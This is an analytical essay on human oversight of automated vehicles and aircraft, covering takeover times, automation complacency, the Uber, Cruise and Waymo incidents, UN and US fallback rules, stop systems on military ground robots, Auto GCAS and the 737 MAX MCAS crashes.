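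Many experiments stop timing too early to show how well people drive after taking over. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* (2026), for example, gives drivers a 5-second warning and times how long they take to press a "takeover" button. Liang and colleagues require a deliberate input, usually more than 2 degrees of steering or 10% of brake travel. That is better, but it still measures only when driving starts, not how well it goes. Earlier reviews summarised by Zhang and colleagues did look at quality. One judged anything under 7 seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and another found that 10 seconds seemed adequate.

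Industrial operators have long known that it takes time to understand what a process is doing. Bainbridge describes operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift at the controls to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no such preparation and acts on minimal information. Their manual skills may also have declined. Experienced operators move a process smoothly to a new setting, while inexperienced ones overshoot back and forth, and Bainbridge points out that an expert who has spent months only monitoring may have become inexperienced again.

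A remote operator starts with less information than even a distracted driver, who sits in the car and can feel it brake. In the remote driving process described in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), the operator waits for a notification, checks and confirms it, connects to the vehicle and assesses the situation before sending a first driving command. If assessing the scene takes even half as long as Kuehn and colleagues' drivers took to check their mirrors, the vehicle will have reached the hazard 30 metres ahead long before the operator can respond. Remote takeover therefore makes sense for a vehicle that has already stopped or can detect a difficulty well in advance, but it can't protect against a sudden hazard.

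### Why people stop watching

In most of these experiments, an alarm signals when the driver must act. Supervision is harder when the person has to notice the failure without an alarm.

Mackworth's vigilance experiments, published in 1950, tested how long people could keep watching for rare signals. Bainbridge concluded from them that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. A shift in a test car lasts much longer. In a survey of driverless-taxi test operators, *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving* (2025) found that 43.8% felt bored and tired after an hour.

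The obvious ways to keep operators alert don't work well. Employers can make them keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Employers can also plant artificial failures, but then operators stop trusting the system. Bainbridge also saw a deeper problem in the reason companies install automation. It decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator can't check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

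Psychologists call the resulting drop in monitoring automation complacency. Automation bias is a related tendency in which operators do look at the screen but accept what it shows, even against other evidence. Automation bias may be the greater danger for a missile crew with 24 seconds to decide, and it is one explanation for why US Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. It can also lead operators to assume that nothing is wrong because no alarm has sounded.

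People become more complacent as automation improves, and they are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the Tempe crash, reviews evidence of this from simulated plant monitoring, air traffic control, aviation crashes and a ship grounding. Someone who has watched a car complete the same route dozens of times has good evidence that looking away for a few seconds is safe, and will be right nearly every time.

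Falling vigilance could in principle cancel out an improvement in the software. Suppose a test car makes ten dangerous errors a month and its operator catches 95% of them, so 0.5 a month get through. The engineers then cut the errors to one a month, but the operator, who now rarely sees an error, catches only 40%. Now 0.6 a month get through, although the software makes a tenth as many errors. These figures are invented, and vigilance may not fall that steeply, but a company that counts only software errors could not tell how far it falls.

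### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber's modified Volvo was on its second lap of a set route through Tempe, travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h). A woman was pushing a bicycle across the dry, lit road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
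| 6 | The operator looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the software labels her a vehicle, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The label switches between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | The label changes to "bicycle", at first motionless, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | The label changes to "other", partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
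| 1.2 | The label changes back to "bicycle", fully in the car's path; the software holds off braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The hold ends, an alert sounds, and the software starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at about 39 mph (63 km/h) |

She died at the scene. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

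The sensors had detected her early enough, but the software couldn't predict her path. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier movements and treated her as a new object. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber trained its human operators to watch for such pedestrians, and the operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

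The operator had a television show streaming on her phone for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward the console, once for 26.5 seconds straight. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

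The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the danger and respond, and judged that this would probably have been enough. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and the pedestrian was in plain view from then on. The NTSB calculated that an operator who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped short of her. That limit looks slightly cautious, because it seems to subtract the full 2.1 seconds of braking from the time available, and a car takes longer to cover the same distance when it is braking. When the operator did look up, impact was about a second away, and the car needed as much distance to stop as it would cover in 1.1 seconds without slowing.

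Uber had also removed several protections that could have made up for her:

- **The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking.** These were off because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming perfect sensors. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and the braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph.
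- **Emergency braking by Uber's system.** Uber feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing, so it added the one-second hold, during which the operator was supposed to step in. No alert told her that the hold had begun. When it ended, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash altogether, and not to soften it.
- **The second operator.** Until about five months earlier, Uber had put two people in each car. It moved to one after a tablet made the note-taking simpler, which let it run more cars.

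About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. She could respond to an alarm at an ordinary speed, even though she later missed a pedestrian in plain view.

### Whether better supervision would be enough

Uber first responded to the Tempe crash by installing a camera system that detected when the operator in the driver's seat had looked away for several seconds, then alerted a second operator in the car and reported to a supervisor. This system would very likely have caught the Tempe operator long before the crash, because seven of her glances in the last three minutes lasted at least 3 seconds. Uber's cars already had cameras, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. Even so, they found 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, so the problem was not limited to her.

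A gaze camera is good at detecting phone use but much worse at detecting when a person's mind has wandered while their eyes are open. The company can discipline people based on what the camera records, which gives them a reason to face forward. Facing forward does not ensure that they will notice a rare failure, and the half-hour limit on vigilance applies even to people who are trying to pay attention.

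Earlier warnings help with events that the car can predict, such as roadworks or the end of a mapped area. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025) describes an experiment with a long warning for drivers who may be asleep. The seat rises from a reclining position, an alarm sounds, and the driver has 30 seconds before the car stops itself. The ten-second handover in UN Regulation 157 is shorter than the 12 to 15 seconds that distracted drivers in a study by Kuehn and colleagues needed to check the mirror and speedometer.

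Liang and colleagues find that outcomes improve as drivers get more warning time than they need, but get worse when the margin becomes too long, perhaps because drivers take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. They propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer, so someone holding a tablet would hear the alarm sooner. The idea is sensible, but it depends on predicting how long the slowest drivers will take, and Liang and colleagues say it needs more research. No warning scheme can help when the software doesn't detect its own failure. In Tempe, the software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. An alarm at that moment would have given the operator about a tenth of a second to start braking at full force.

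The usual proposal for remote operators is to give each one fewer vehicles, which shortens the wait for help, and some laws set a ratio. Suppose each vehicle asks for help at random, after two hours of driving on average, and each request takes three minutes. With 20 vehicles per operator, the operator is already busy about 45% of the time when a vehicle needs help. With five vehicles, that falls to about 10%. With one vehicle there is no queue, but the operator has a single car to watch and almost nothing to do, like the woman in Tempe. A low ratio is worth having for vehicles that call for help, but it does little for a vehicle that fails without calling.

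Automatic stops, which people can also trigger, are the only one of these measures that doesn't need a person to react in time in a fast emergency. In Volvo's simulation, braking began 1.4 seconds before impact, when the operator was still looking at the console. The drawback is false alarms, which were Uber's reason for the one-second hold. Uber dropped the hold after the crash and reported no rise in needless hard braking, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this is weak evidence about faster roads.

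With a weapon, by contrast, the automatic action is the dangerous one. If the missile crew hasn't decided after 24 seconds, the system either fires or holds fire by default, and someone has to choose that default before the missile appears.

Even in a car with good automatic braking, a stop button is useful when a problem develops slowly, such as when a robotaxi is creeping towards a flooded underpass. A passenger who needs fifteen seconds to realise what is happening and find the button may still stop the car before it reaches the water. But if a robotaxi has stopped across the exit of a fire station, someone needs to be able to move it, which a stop button can't do.

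## Where a stop leaves the vehicle: cars and ground robots

Whether a car's stop is safe depends on where the car ends up and how long it stays there. Stopping looks easiest on land, because a parked car doesn't fall, sink or drift, and with its brakes locked it needs no power to stay in place. But it still takes up part of the road, where other cars can run into it and a fire engine may need to get past.

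### From fault to recovery

When a driverless car can't continue normally, it goes through a fallback. The software detects a reason to stop, chooses a place and drives there, which puts the car in its minimal risk condition. A remote assistant, a technician or a tow truck then has to get it moving again. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a UK paper from September 2026, the reasons for a fallback are collisions, faults, a remote command to shut the system down, leaving the conditions the system can handle, and a user's failure to take over when asked.

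The choice of place is often the hardest part, because pulling over depends on steering and perception that the car may have just lost.

The safest place for a car to stop depends partly on how quickly the company can send help, which the software can only estimate. As an invented example, suppose a car stopped in a fast lane has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hit each minute. Pulling over causes a crash once in 20,000 attempts when the sensors work, and once in 500 when the main camera has failed. If help takes ten minutes to arrive, the risk of waiting in the lane is about 1 in 1,000. With working sensors, pulling over is about twenty times safer than waiting, ignoring the smaller risk of standing on the hard shoulder. With a failed camera, pulling over is twice as dangerous as waiting, and the car should stay in its lane unless help will take more than 20 minutes.

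The UN's new rules on automated driving call the end point a "mitigated risk condition" instead of a "minimal risk condition". The new name is more accurate, because a car stopped in the middle lane of a tunnel is safer than one driving blind but still in danger. Canada proposed in September 2026 that the rules give examples of resting positions (in the lane, on the shoulder, in a parking spot) and require the system to select a condition as well as try to reach it. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from SAE, the engineering body behind the levels of driving automation, responded to draft guidance that let cars with no fallback user meet a lower standard. SAE wanted every automated car that leaves its operating conditions to aim for a safe location where stopping is legal.

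### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, and stopped with her underneath. It then drove towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

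Cruise explained the second movement in a recall notice that November, which covered 950 cars. The software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and responded by pulling the car over, out of traffic. Pulling over is reasonable after a scraped door, but here the fallback relied on the same perception that had just lost track of a pedestrian. The car would have done far less harm by staying in its lane.

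No remote operator could have prevented the dragging. Even if the car averaged half its top speed, it covered the 6 metres in less than four seconds, and takeover experiments suggest that a person needs longer than that just to understand the scene. The car would have needed software already programmed to keep it stopped.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars everywhere. This emergency stop of the whole fleet came three weeks late, and in the meantime Cruise's other cars were running software with the same flaw.

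A draft of the UN's global rules contained a remedy that would have worked here. After a collision, a car would remain stationary unless a "road safety agent", such as a police officer, directed otherwise. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objected that the draft seems to rely on an agent being nearby and immediately available, which isn't true in much of the country. The objection has some force, because a car that clips a deer on an unlit rural highway could stand in the lane for an hour, and the next driver may not see it. It supports letting more people release the car, but it is a weak argument for letting the software do so. A remote assistant could release the car after checking cameras that show the ground around and under it. Without such cameras, the assistant could ask a passenger or passer-by to look.

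### The San Francisco blackout

The cars in the next case were working properly. Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, operated hundreds of cars in the city. Some turned on their hazard lights and stopped before dark junctions. Others stopped in the middle of them, and drivers had to swerve around the cars. Waymo paused its service that day.

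Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go. techyes' *Waymo explains Saturday's self-driving shutdown in San Francisco* quotes the company as saying that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the shutdown, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Each request was a precaution, but hundreds of cars sent them within the same few hours, and the resulting delays blocked junctions.

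Such a backlog can bring most of a fleet to a standstill. Consider a hypothetical fleet of 500 cars with ten remote assistants, each of whom needs a minute per request. On a normal day, each car sends a request about every two hours, so the assistants receive about four a minute and have time to spare. In a blackout, suppose that each car needs help after every 15 minutes of driving. The assistants can still clear only ten requests a minute, so each car gets help once every 50 minutes. It drives for 15 of those minutes and waits for the other 35. At any moment, about 350 of the 500 cars are stopped and blocking traffic.

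| Change | Cars standing still |
|---|---|
| None | About 350 |
| Twice as many assistants | About 200 |
| Cars ask half as often | About 200 |
| Cars ask a quarter as often | About 10 |

The company would need more than 30 assistants to eliminate the queue by hiring, three times as many as would give it plenty of slack on a day without a blackout. California's SB 1246, a 2026 bill, addresses the ratio of operators to vehicles. A ratio based on ordinary days assumes that cars need help at random and independently, which isn't true in a blackout. A rule could instead require the company to show what its cars do when the help they expect doesn't come. Waymo chose to change the software. It said afterwards that it had adopted the confirmation checks during its early deployment, and that it would adapt them to its present scale and give the cars information about power cuts.

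Adding staff also doesn't help if requests can't reach them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage knocked out mobile phone networks as well as traffic signals, and noted that an earthquake, flood or fire could stop hundreds of robotaxis at once. Fire engines most need clear roads during these same emergencies.

### The Fourth of July

More than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's northern waterfront for the fireworks on 4 July 2026. Dozens of Waymo cars stalled in the gridlock afterwards, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). Several ran out of charge, and they blocked traffic for hours. Benzinga's *San Francisco Mayor Calls for Stricter Robotaxi Rules After Waymo Traffic Chaos* (2026), citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reports that the cars stalled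 in travel lanes as well as parking areas.

If a car's battery is flat, a remote assistant can't clear it to proceed and a police officer can't drive it away. It needs a charger or a tow truck, which has to get through the same traffic. A stationary car still uses energy while its computers, sensors and air conditioning are on. If they draw a hypothetical 3 kilowatts, a car that enters a jam with 4.5 kilowatt-hours left will run out of energy in an hour and a half, even if it never moves.

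Since the city announces its fireworks weeks ahead, the easiest protection was to keep cars out of the area, or at least to require more battery charge before they entered. These are advance limits, which are set before the trip and hold even when nobody can reach the vehicle. They don't work for unexpected events such as a substation fire.

One of the cars drove over a lit firework and caught fire. A passenger in a burning car needs the car to stop and the doors to open.

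The legal consequences of a mass stall were unclear. Gazetteer SF asked the district attorney how Waymo could be held accountable for blocked roads, and got no answer by its deadline. It noted that the same office had recently tried to prosecute seven protesters who blocked the Golden Gate Bridge in 2024, on charges that included false imprisonment of the people stuck in traffic. Mayor Daniel Lurie, a supporter of Waymo's expansion, didn't mention the company in his first statement, but by 16 July he was calling for stricter rules on robotaxis.

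### What the UN rules let people command

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that steer and brake for themselves on motorways while a driver sits ready to take over. It first applied in 2021 to speeds of up to 60 km/h, and later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h. The driver can override the system by steering firmly enough or by braking harder than it does. The steering threshold keeps a knee against the wheel from overriding the system by accident. The car may weaken or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision.

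When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand. If the driver doesn't respond, the car waits at least ten seconds before it begins to stop itself, or less after a severe failure. It normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, it travels about 360 metres during the ten seconds and another 160 while braking, so the whole process takes about 19 seconds and half a kilometre. This is suitable when the car is approaching the end of a mapped area, but much too slow to avoid an obstacle.

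Once stopped, the car must not move off without manual input, and the driver has to restart the engine before using the automation again. This closely resembles the deliberate reset on a factory machine. A robotaxi with nobody on board can't be reset this way, so someone makes the equivalent decision remotely.

Robotaxis fall under the global rules of June 2026, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, which have much the same content but belong to different treaties. Under the United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, Regulation 185 will not take effect if more than one-fifth of the parties to its treaty object within six months, so it was not yet in force in early December. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) states that Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles.

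The global regulation does not directly bind the parties. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, says that each party starts its own process for incorporating the text and can state in writing that it is unable to do so.

Both regulations distinguish features that rely on a fallback user from features that don't. A user can ask either kind of system to deactivate, but drafters are still working out when the system must comply. This matters if, for example, a passenger wakes from a nap at 110 km/h and presses "off". Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council worried that the text could be misread as requiring the car to begin handing over immediately. Under their proposals of September 2026, a car that doesn't rely on a fallback user would begin the handover only if it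 determined that the person was available to drive. It would keep safe control throughout, give up control gradually as the person took over, and take some back if the driving became unsafe. If the person never properly engaged, the car could cancel the handover, continue driving and explain why.

This means the car can refuse a request to turn off automated driving, which is right when turning it off would leave a moving car without a competent driver. The car shouldn't apply the same test to a request to stop, since a passenger doesn't need to be fit to drive to get out. The European Union's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles treat the two requests differently, and require that occupants have a way to ask the car to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre and stop.

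Police and other road safety agents have a stronger position. Under draft guidance from April 2026, on another GlobalAutoRegs page, the car should detect and respond to their instructions, such as to pull over, give way, stay put after a collision, move out of the way or avoid a particular road. These instructions may come through lights, sirens, recorded messages or written signs. To comply, a manufacturer may also rely on remote intervention or let the officer drive the car. If the car has a fallback user, it can hand over to that person.

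The regulations require a safety case, which must also show that the fallback is safe. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) calls for testing in simulation, on tracks and on roads.

The guidance has a gap concerning where a car stops. Under a July 2026 revision, a fallback fails if the car doesn't reach a safe state in the way the manufacturer's safety case describes. The revision dropped provisions about the chosen stop location, and the drafters postponed the question of a parked car whose position contributes to a crash. Under this wording, a robotaxi that stops in a junction has not failed if it stopped as its safety case describes. A separate requirement forbids unreasonable disruption of traffic, but its guidance covers ordinary manoeuvres such as joining a motorway or waiting to turn. Regulators could close the gap by judging the safety case on where cars have actually stopped and for how long.

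Remote assistance is listed for the next phase of work, which began with planning meetings in autumn 2026 and whose drafts are due by January 2029. Besides remote assistance and remote driving, a UK paper for that phase lists remote termination, which disables the automation until someone lifts the order, and remote fleet management, which means observing the vehicles without driving them.

The UK also suggests possible requirements for how a car should perform when the remote support it relies on is unavailable, as happened in the blackout. Two years is a long time to leave that problem unresolved.

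### What American states require

In the United States, binding rules on stalled robotaxis come mainly from the states. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on emergency responders, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. It opened a year-long comment period on 31 July 2026.

California's 2026 rules go furthest. They require companies to respond to emergency officials within 30 seconds and to clear their vehicles from an area within two minutes of officials declaring it off limits. Penalties for blocking emergency responders take effect later.

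Both time limits address real failures, but each depends on conditions that may not hold in a large emergency. Answering within 30 seconds requires free staff and a working phone network, but during the blackout at least some of Waymo's staff had a backlog and parts of the network were down. In two minutes, a car moving at 20 km/h can travel about 670 metres, but in the gridlock of 4 July it might not have travelled one block. The power to close an area would be more useful if officials used it before the crowd arrived.

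Texas relies more on what companies prepare in advance. Under a law passed in 2025, a company needs state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially. It must state that its vehicles can reach a minimal risk condition if the automation stops working, and give emergency services a plan that explains how to contact a support specialist and move the vehicle safely. The state can suspend or restrict a company whose vehicles endanger the public. Writing a plan is easier than meeting California's two-minute clearance duty, which a fire crew facing a stalled car on a bridge would probably prefer. But a crew that has read the plan can still use it when nobody answers the phone.

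### Passenger, remote assistant, police officer

These rules give different people power over the same car, and each is good at something the others can't do.

| Person | Advantage | What has to work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger with a stop button | Is in the car, so no radio delay | The button and the brakes | May not see what is behind; can't move the car afterwards |
| Remote assistant | Can clear a stopped car to go on | The link, the cameras and enough staff | One outage affects the whole fleet |
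| Police officer | Knows what is happening at the scene | Recognition of the officer's signals, or a way to reach the company | An impostor can give the same signals |

A passenger's stop button is the most robust of the three and the least flexible. Pressing it should normally make the car stop at the nearest acceptable place, which in a tunnel might be 300 metres ahead. The car should immediately tell the passenger that it is going to stop there, or they will assume the button is broken and may try to open the door.

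A remote assistant is the obvious person to undo a stop. Since the car is already stationary, what the assistant can see matters more than how fast they react. With a roof camera, they can easily judge whether the junction is clear, but not whether someone is under the car.

An officer directing traffic around a fire has better information than the car, and drivers have a legal duty to obey. But a robber in a reflective vest can give the same hand signal, and the car can't ask for identification. Stopping for an impostor on a busy street delays the trip by a few minutes and may frighten the passenger, whereas letting an impostor drive gives them control of the car with the passenger inside. It therefore makes sense for the car to obey a hand signal to stop from anyone who looks official, but to require confirmation from the company before it unlocks its controls.

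Orders can also conflict. If a passenger presses stop while an officer is waving the car out of a fire engine's way, the car should clear the road before stopping. After a collision, however, the car should stay still until somebody has checked that moving it won't hurt anyone.

### Military ground robots

Armies use a radio version of the wired factory emergency stop on their ground robots. The U.S. Army's test procedure *Safe Operation of Mobile Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV) Systems* (2010) covers robots that a person drives remotely. It excludes autonomous robots, although it was meant to prepare for testing them. It requires any robot that could injure or kill someone to have an independent emergency shutdown system, and testers must verify that the system works before any other testing or training.

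Testers use "independent" strictly, to mean a shutdown method that doesn't use the robot's own data link and isn't intended to be part of the robot. The test centre may install its own. This protects well against a shared failure, but the most reliable stop can stay behind on the test range when the robot goes to a unit. Soldiers would then depend on whatever stop the manufacturer built in, which may well send its command over the same link they use for driving.

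To test the shutdown, testers restrain or confine the robot, set it turning in a slow, wide circle and trigger each system one at a time. As part of the same procedure, they test the link by connecting the robot to its controller by cable and weakening the signal step by step until it fails. They leave the robot cut off for three minutes or 120% of its programmed waiting time, whichever is longer, in case it does something undocumented. Then they restore the signal gradually and watch the robot, because one that suddenly resumes an old command could be as dangerous as one that never stopped.

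The programmed waiting time is a compromise. A robot moving at 15 km/h that waits five seconds before reacting to a lost signal will travel about 21 metres on its last instructions. With a half-second wait it would travel about 2 metres, but it would also halt at every brief loss of signal.

The Army judges a stop by whether people can safely approach the robot afterwards. A stationary robot with its engine running and its arm raised is still unsafe to approach. The controller therefore has to report the gear, the brakes, the engine and electrical power, and the position of moving parts such as turrets and arms, and testers check those reports against independent measurements. Until testers trust the shutdown, they keep people far enough away to be safe if the robot runs away at full throttle.

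Even on a test range, a driverless vehicle may need more than one kind of stop. During its 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could send two radio commands. "Pause" halted a vehicle so that it could continue later, for example when another one was in its way. "Disable" shut the vehicle down, which made it safer to walk up to than a paused one.

All of this assumes that the robot's surroundings are peaceful. Suppose an uncrewed supply truck is third in a convoy of eight on a narrow road, and the convoy comes under fire. If an operator stops the truck, or if it stops itself because the enemy is jamming the radio, five vehicles are stuck behind it where the attackers want them. Somebody may have to get out of an armoured vehicle to push the truck aside. Stopping is worse still for a robot carrying a wounded soldier, because it can leave the casualty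 in the open. The enemy also gets the equipment, and perhaps the data, of any robot that is abandoned.

Stopping automatically on loss of signal is nearly always the right response on a test range, where interference is accidental. In battle, however, this rule lets an enemy with a strong enough transmitter halt every robot that follows it, without having to hit any of them.

Yet continuing to move isn't clearly better than stopping. A runaway robot among the army's own troops could crush someone within seconds, so a soldier beside it needs a stop that works immediately, even under fire. The same robot may need to keep moving when it is 200 metres further on. Its response can't depend on a guess about which situation applies, particularly if the link has failed and it can't reliably distinguish friendly soldiers from others.

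A commander could set the robot's response to a lost signal before each leg. In the assembly area and near dismounted troops, the robot would stop on any loss of signal. On an exposed road, it might finish crossing or retrace its route, then stop at a chosen point under cover. A physical stop button on the hull would work throughout, so that a nearby soldier at risk of being run over could stop the robot. An enemy that close could also press it, but could by then disable the robot in other ways.

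## When the crew and the machine disagree

A stop button like the one on a ground robot's hull is little use on an aeroplane in flight or a warship under way, so their crews have to steer away from danger. Control authority determines whose command the craft follows when the crew and the automation conflict, and either a person or the software can hold it.

### Who prevails

A pilot may pull the nose up hard just as the flight software calculates that the aircraft is about to stall. If the design always lets the pilot override the software, the software may sound a warning or shake the control column, but the aircraft does what the pilot commands and stalls if the software was right.

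A designer can instead let the machine override the pilot at set limits. The aircraft follows the pilot's commands until one would cross a limit, then holds at that limit. Airbus airliners work this way in normal operation, so an A320 pilot can pull the sidestick all the way back without stalling the aircraft.

Under another arrangement, the software takes over from the pilot only when a crash is seconds away, and gives control back once it has averted the crash. Automatic emergency braking in cars is a familiar example.

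A pilot who can always override the software can fly a sound aircraft into a hill. Software limits on the pilot's commands need working sensors, so the computer on Air France Flight 447 dropped its stall protection when the airspeed readings failed. An emergency system does harm if it mistakes a normal manoeuvre for an emergency. Whether the pilot or the software should have the final say depends on which is more likely to be wrong in a given situation and how much harm each mistake would do, so the answer can differ between functions of the same aircraft.

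### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have blacked out in a tight turn, lost track of which way is up, or concentrated on a target for too long. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The US Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent them.

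The system runs in the background throughout a flight. According to Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s Seven Years Ahead of Schedule* (2020), a text sponsored by Lockheed Martin, it uses the aircraft's precise position, its performance and a stored terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The recovery starts automatically, but the pilot can override it.

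The hard part is choosing when the system should step in. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, specifies that it should activate only when a ground collision would otherwise occur, which pushes the trigger as late as possible. A fighter diving at 45 degrees at 250 metres per second (900 km/h) loses about 180 metres of height every second. If it takes one second to roll upright and then pulls up at 5 g, it needs roughly 640 metres to level out. With a hypothetical safety margin of 60 metres, the system has to act at 700 metres, about four seconds before impact.

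If the system acted three seconds earlier, at about 1,230 metres, it would leave more room for error. But a pilot attacking a ground target might intend to pull out at 900 metres, and the system would ruin the attack. After a few interrupted attacks, pilots might start overriding the system by habit, even when it was right.

Host reports in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* that the F-35A version adds a step: it first prompts the pilot to act, takes temporary control only if the pilot doesn't respond, and then hands it back.

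In May 2016 a pilot from an allied air force lost consciousness in an F-16 during a training manoeuvre. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*, the aircraft's automated system detected the coming crash, took over and rolled the aircraft upright. The pilot was alone, so no override by a human on board could have worked.

By late 2024, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credited the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that it can prevent 98% of crashes of this kind, but the recorded saves are better evidence than a developer's estimate. The F-35 received the system in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

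Avoiding collisions with the ground is the strongest case for letting automation override a person, partly because the problem suits software well. The ground doesn't move, engineers can map it in advance, and the right response is nearly always to roll upright and climb. A needless recovery usually just spoils a manoeuvre, while a missed one destroys the aircraft and probably kills the pilot. Avoiding other aircraft is harder because they move and their pilots may also take evasive action. The same developers have also built a system for that and combined the two.

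A pilot who is conscious but disoriented could feel certain that the aircraft is climbing and cancel a recovery that would have saved it. Removing the pilot's ability to cancel would prevent this, but it would leave the pilot unable to intervene if the terrain data or the navigation were wrong.

### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after software took control because of a false sensor reading. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled with its nose high. To meet certification rules, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

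MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Pilots could counter it with electric trim switches on the control column, but if a false reading from that sensor persisted, MCAS activated again seconds after they let go. The Seattle Times points out that this repetition gave MCAS effectively unlimited power over the stabiliser.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS soon after take-off.

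To stop it, a crew had to do several things in the right order:

1. Recognise that the stabiliser was moving when it shouldn't, while other warnings were going off.
2. Use the electric trim switches to bring the nose back up.
3. Flip two cutout switches beside the throttles, which disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor.
4. Turn a wheel by hand to make any further adjustment.

The order mattered because the cutout switches also disabled the pilots' own electric trim. A crew that flipped them too early was left with the stabiliser pointing the nose down and only the hand wheel to correct it. At high speed, the force of the air on the tail can make that wheel extremely hard to turn.

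The Ethiopian flight lasted six minutes. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that the left sensor's reading went wrong ten seconds after the nose lifted for take-off, triggering a stall warning. MCAS began pushing the nose down about a minute into the flight. At one point the stabiliser reached 0.4 on a scale where 4.7 is level flight and 0 is fully nose-down. The crew called for the cutout switches 35 seconds after MCAS first activated, and flipped them.

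They still couldn't recover. The engines stayed at take-off thrust, so the aircraft kept gaining speed and the crew found it harder to hold the nose up. According to AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance (Updated)*, the flight data indicate that the crew switched the electric trim back on. Thirty-two seconds before the crash, they nudged the stabiliser up twice, from 2.1 to 2.3 units. MCAS then drove it down to 1.0 in five seconds. The aircraft hit the ground at about 500 knots (930 km/h).

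The US House Transportation Committee found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and the pilot called the result catastrophic. US guidelines assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Given the test pilot's time, an airline crew that took 35 seconds with a stall warning going off was not obviously slow.

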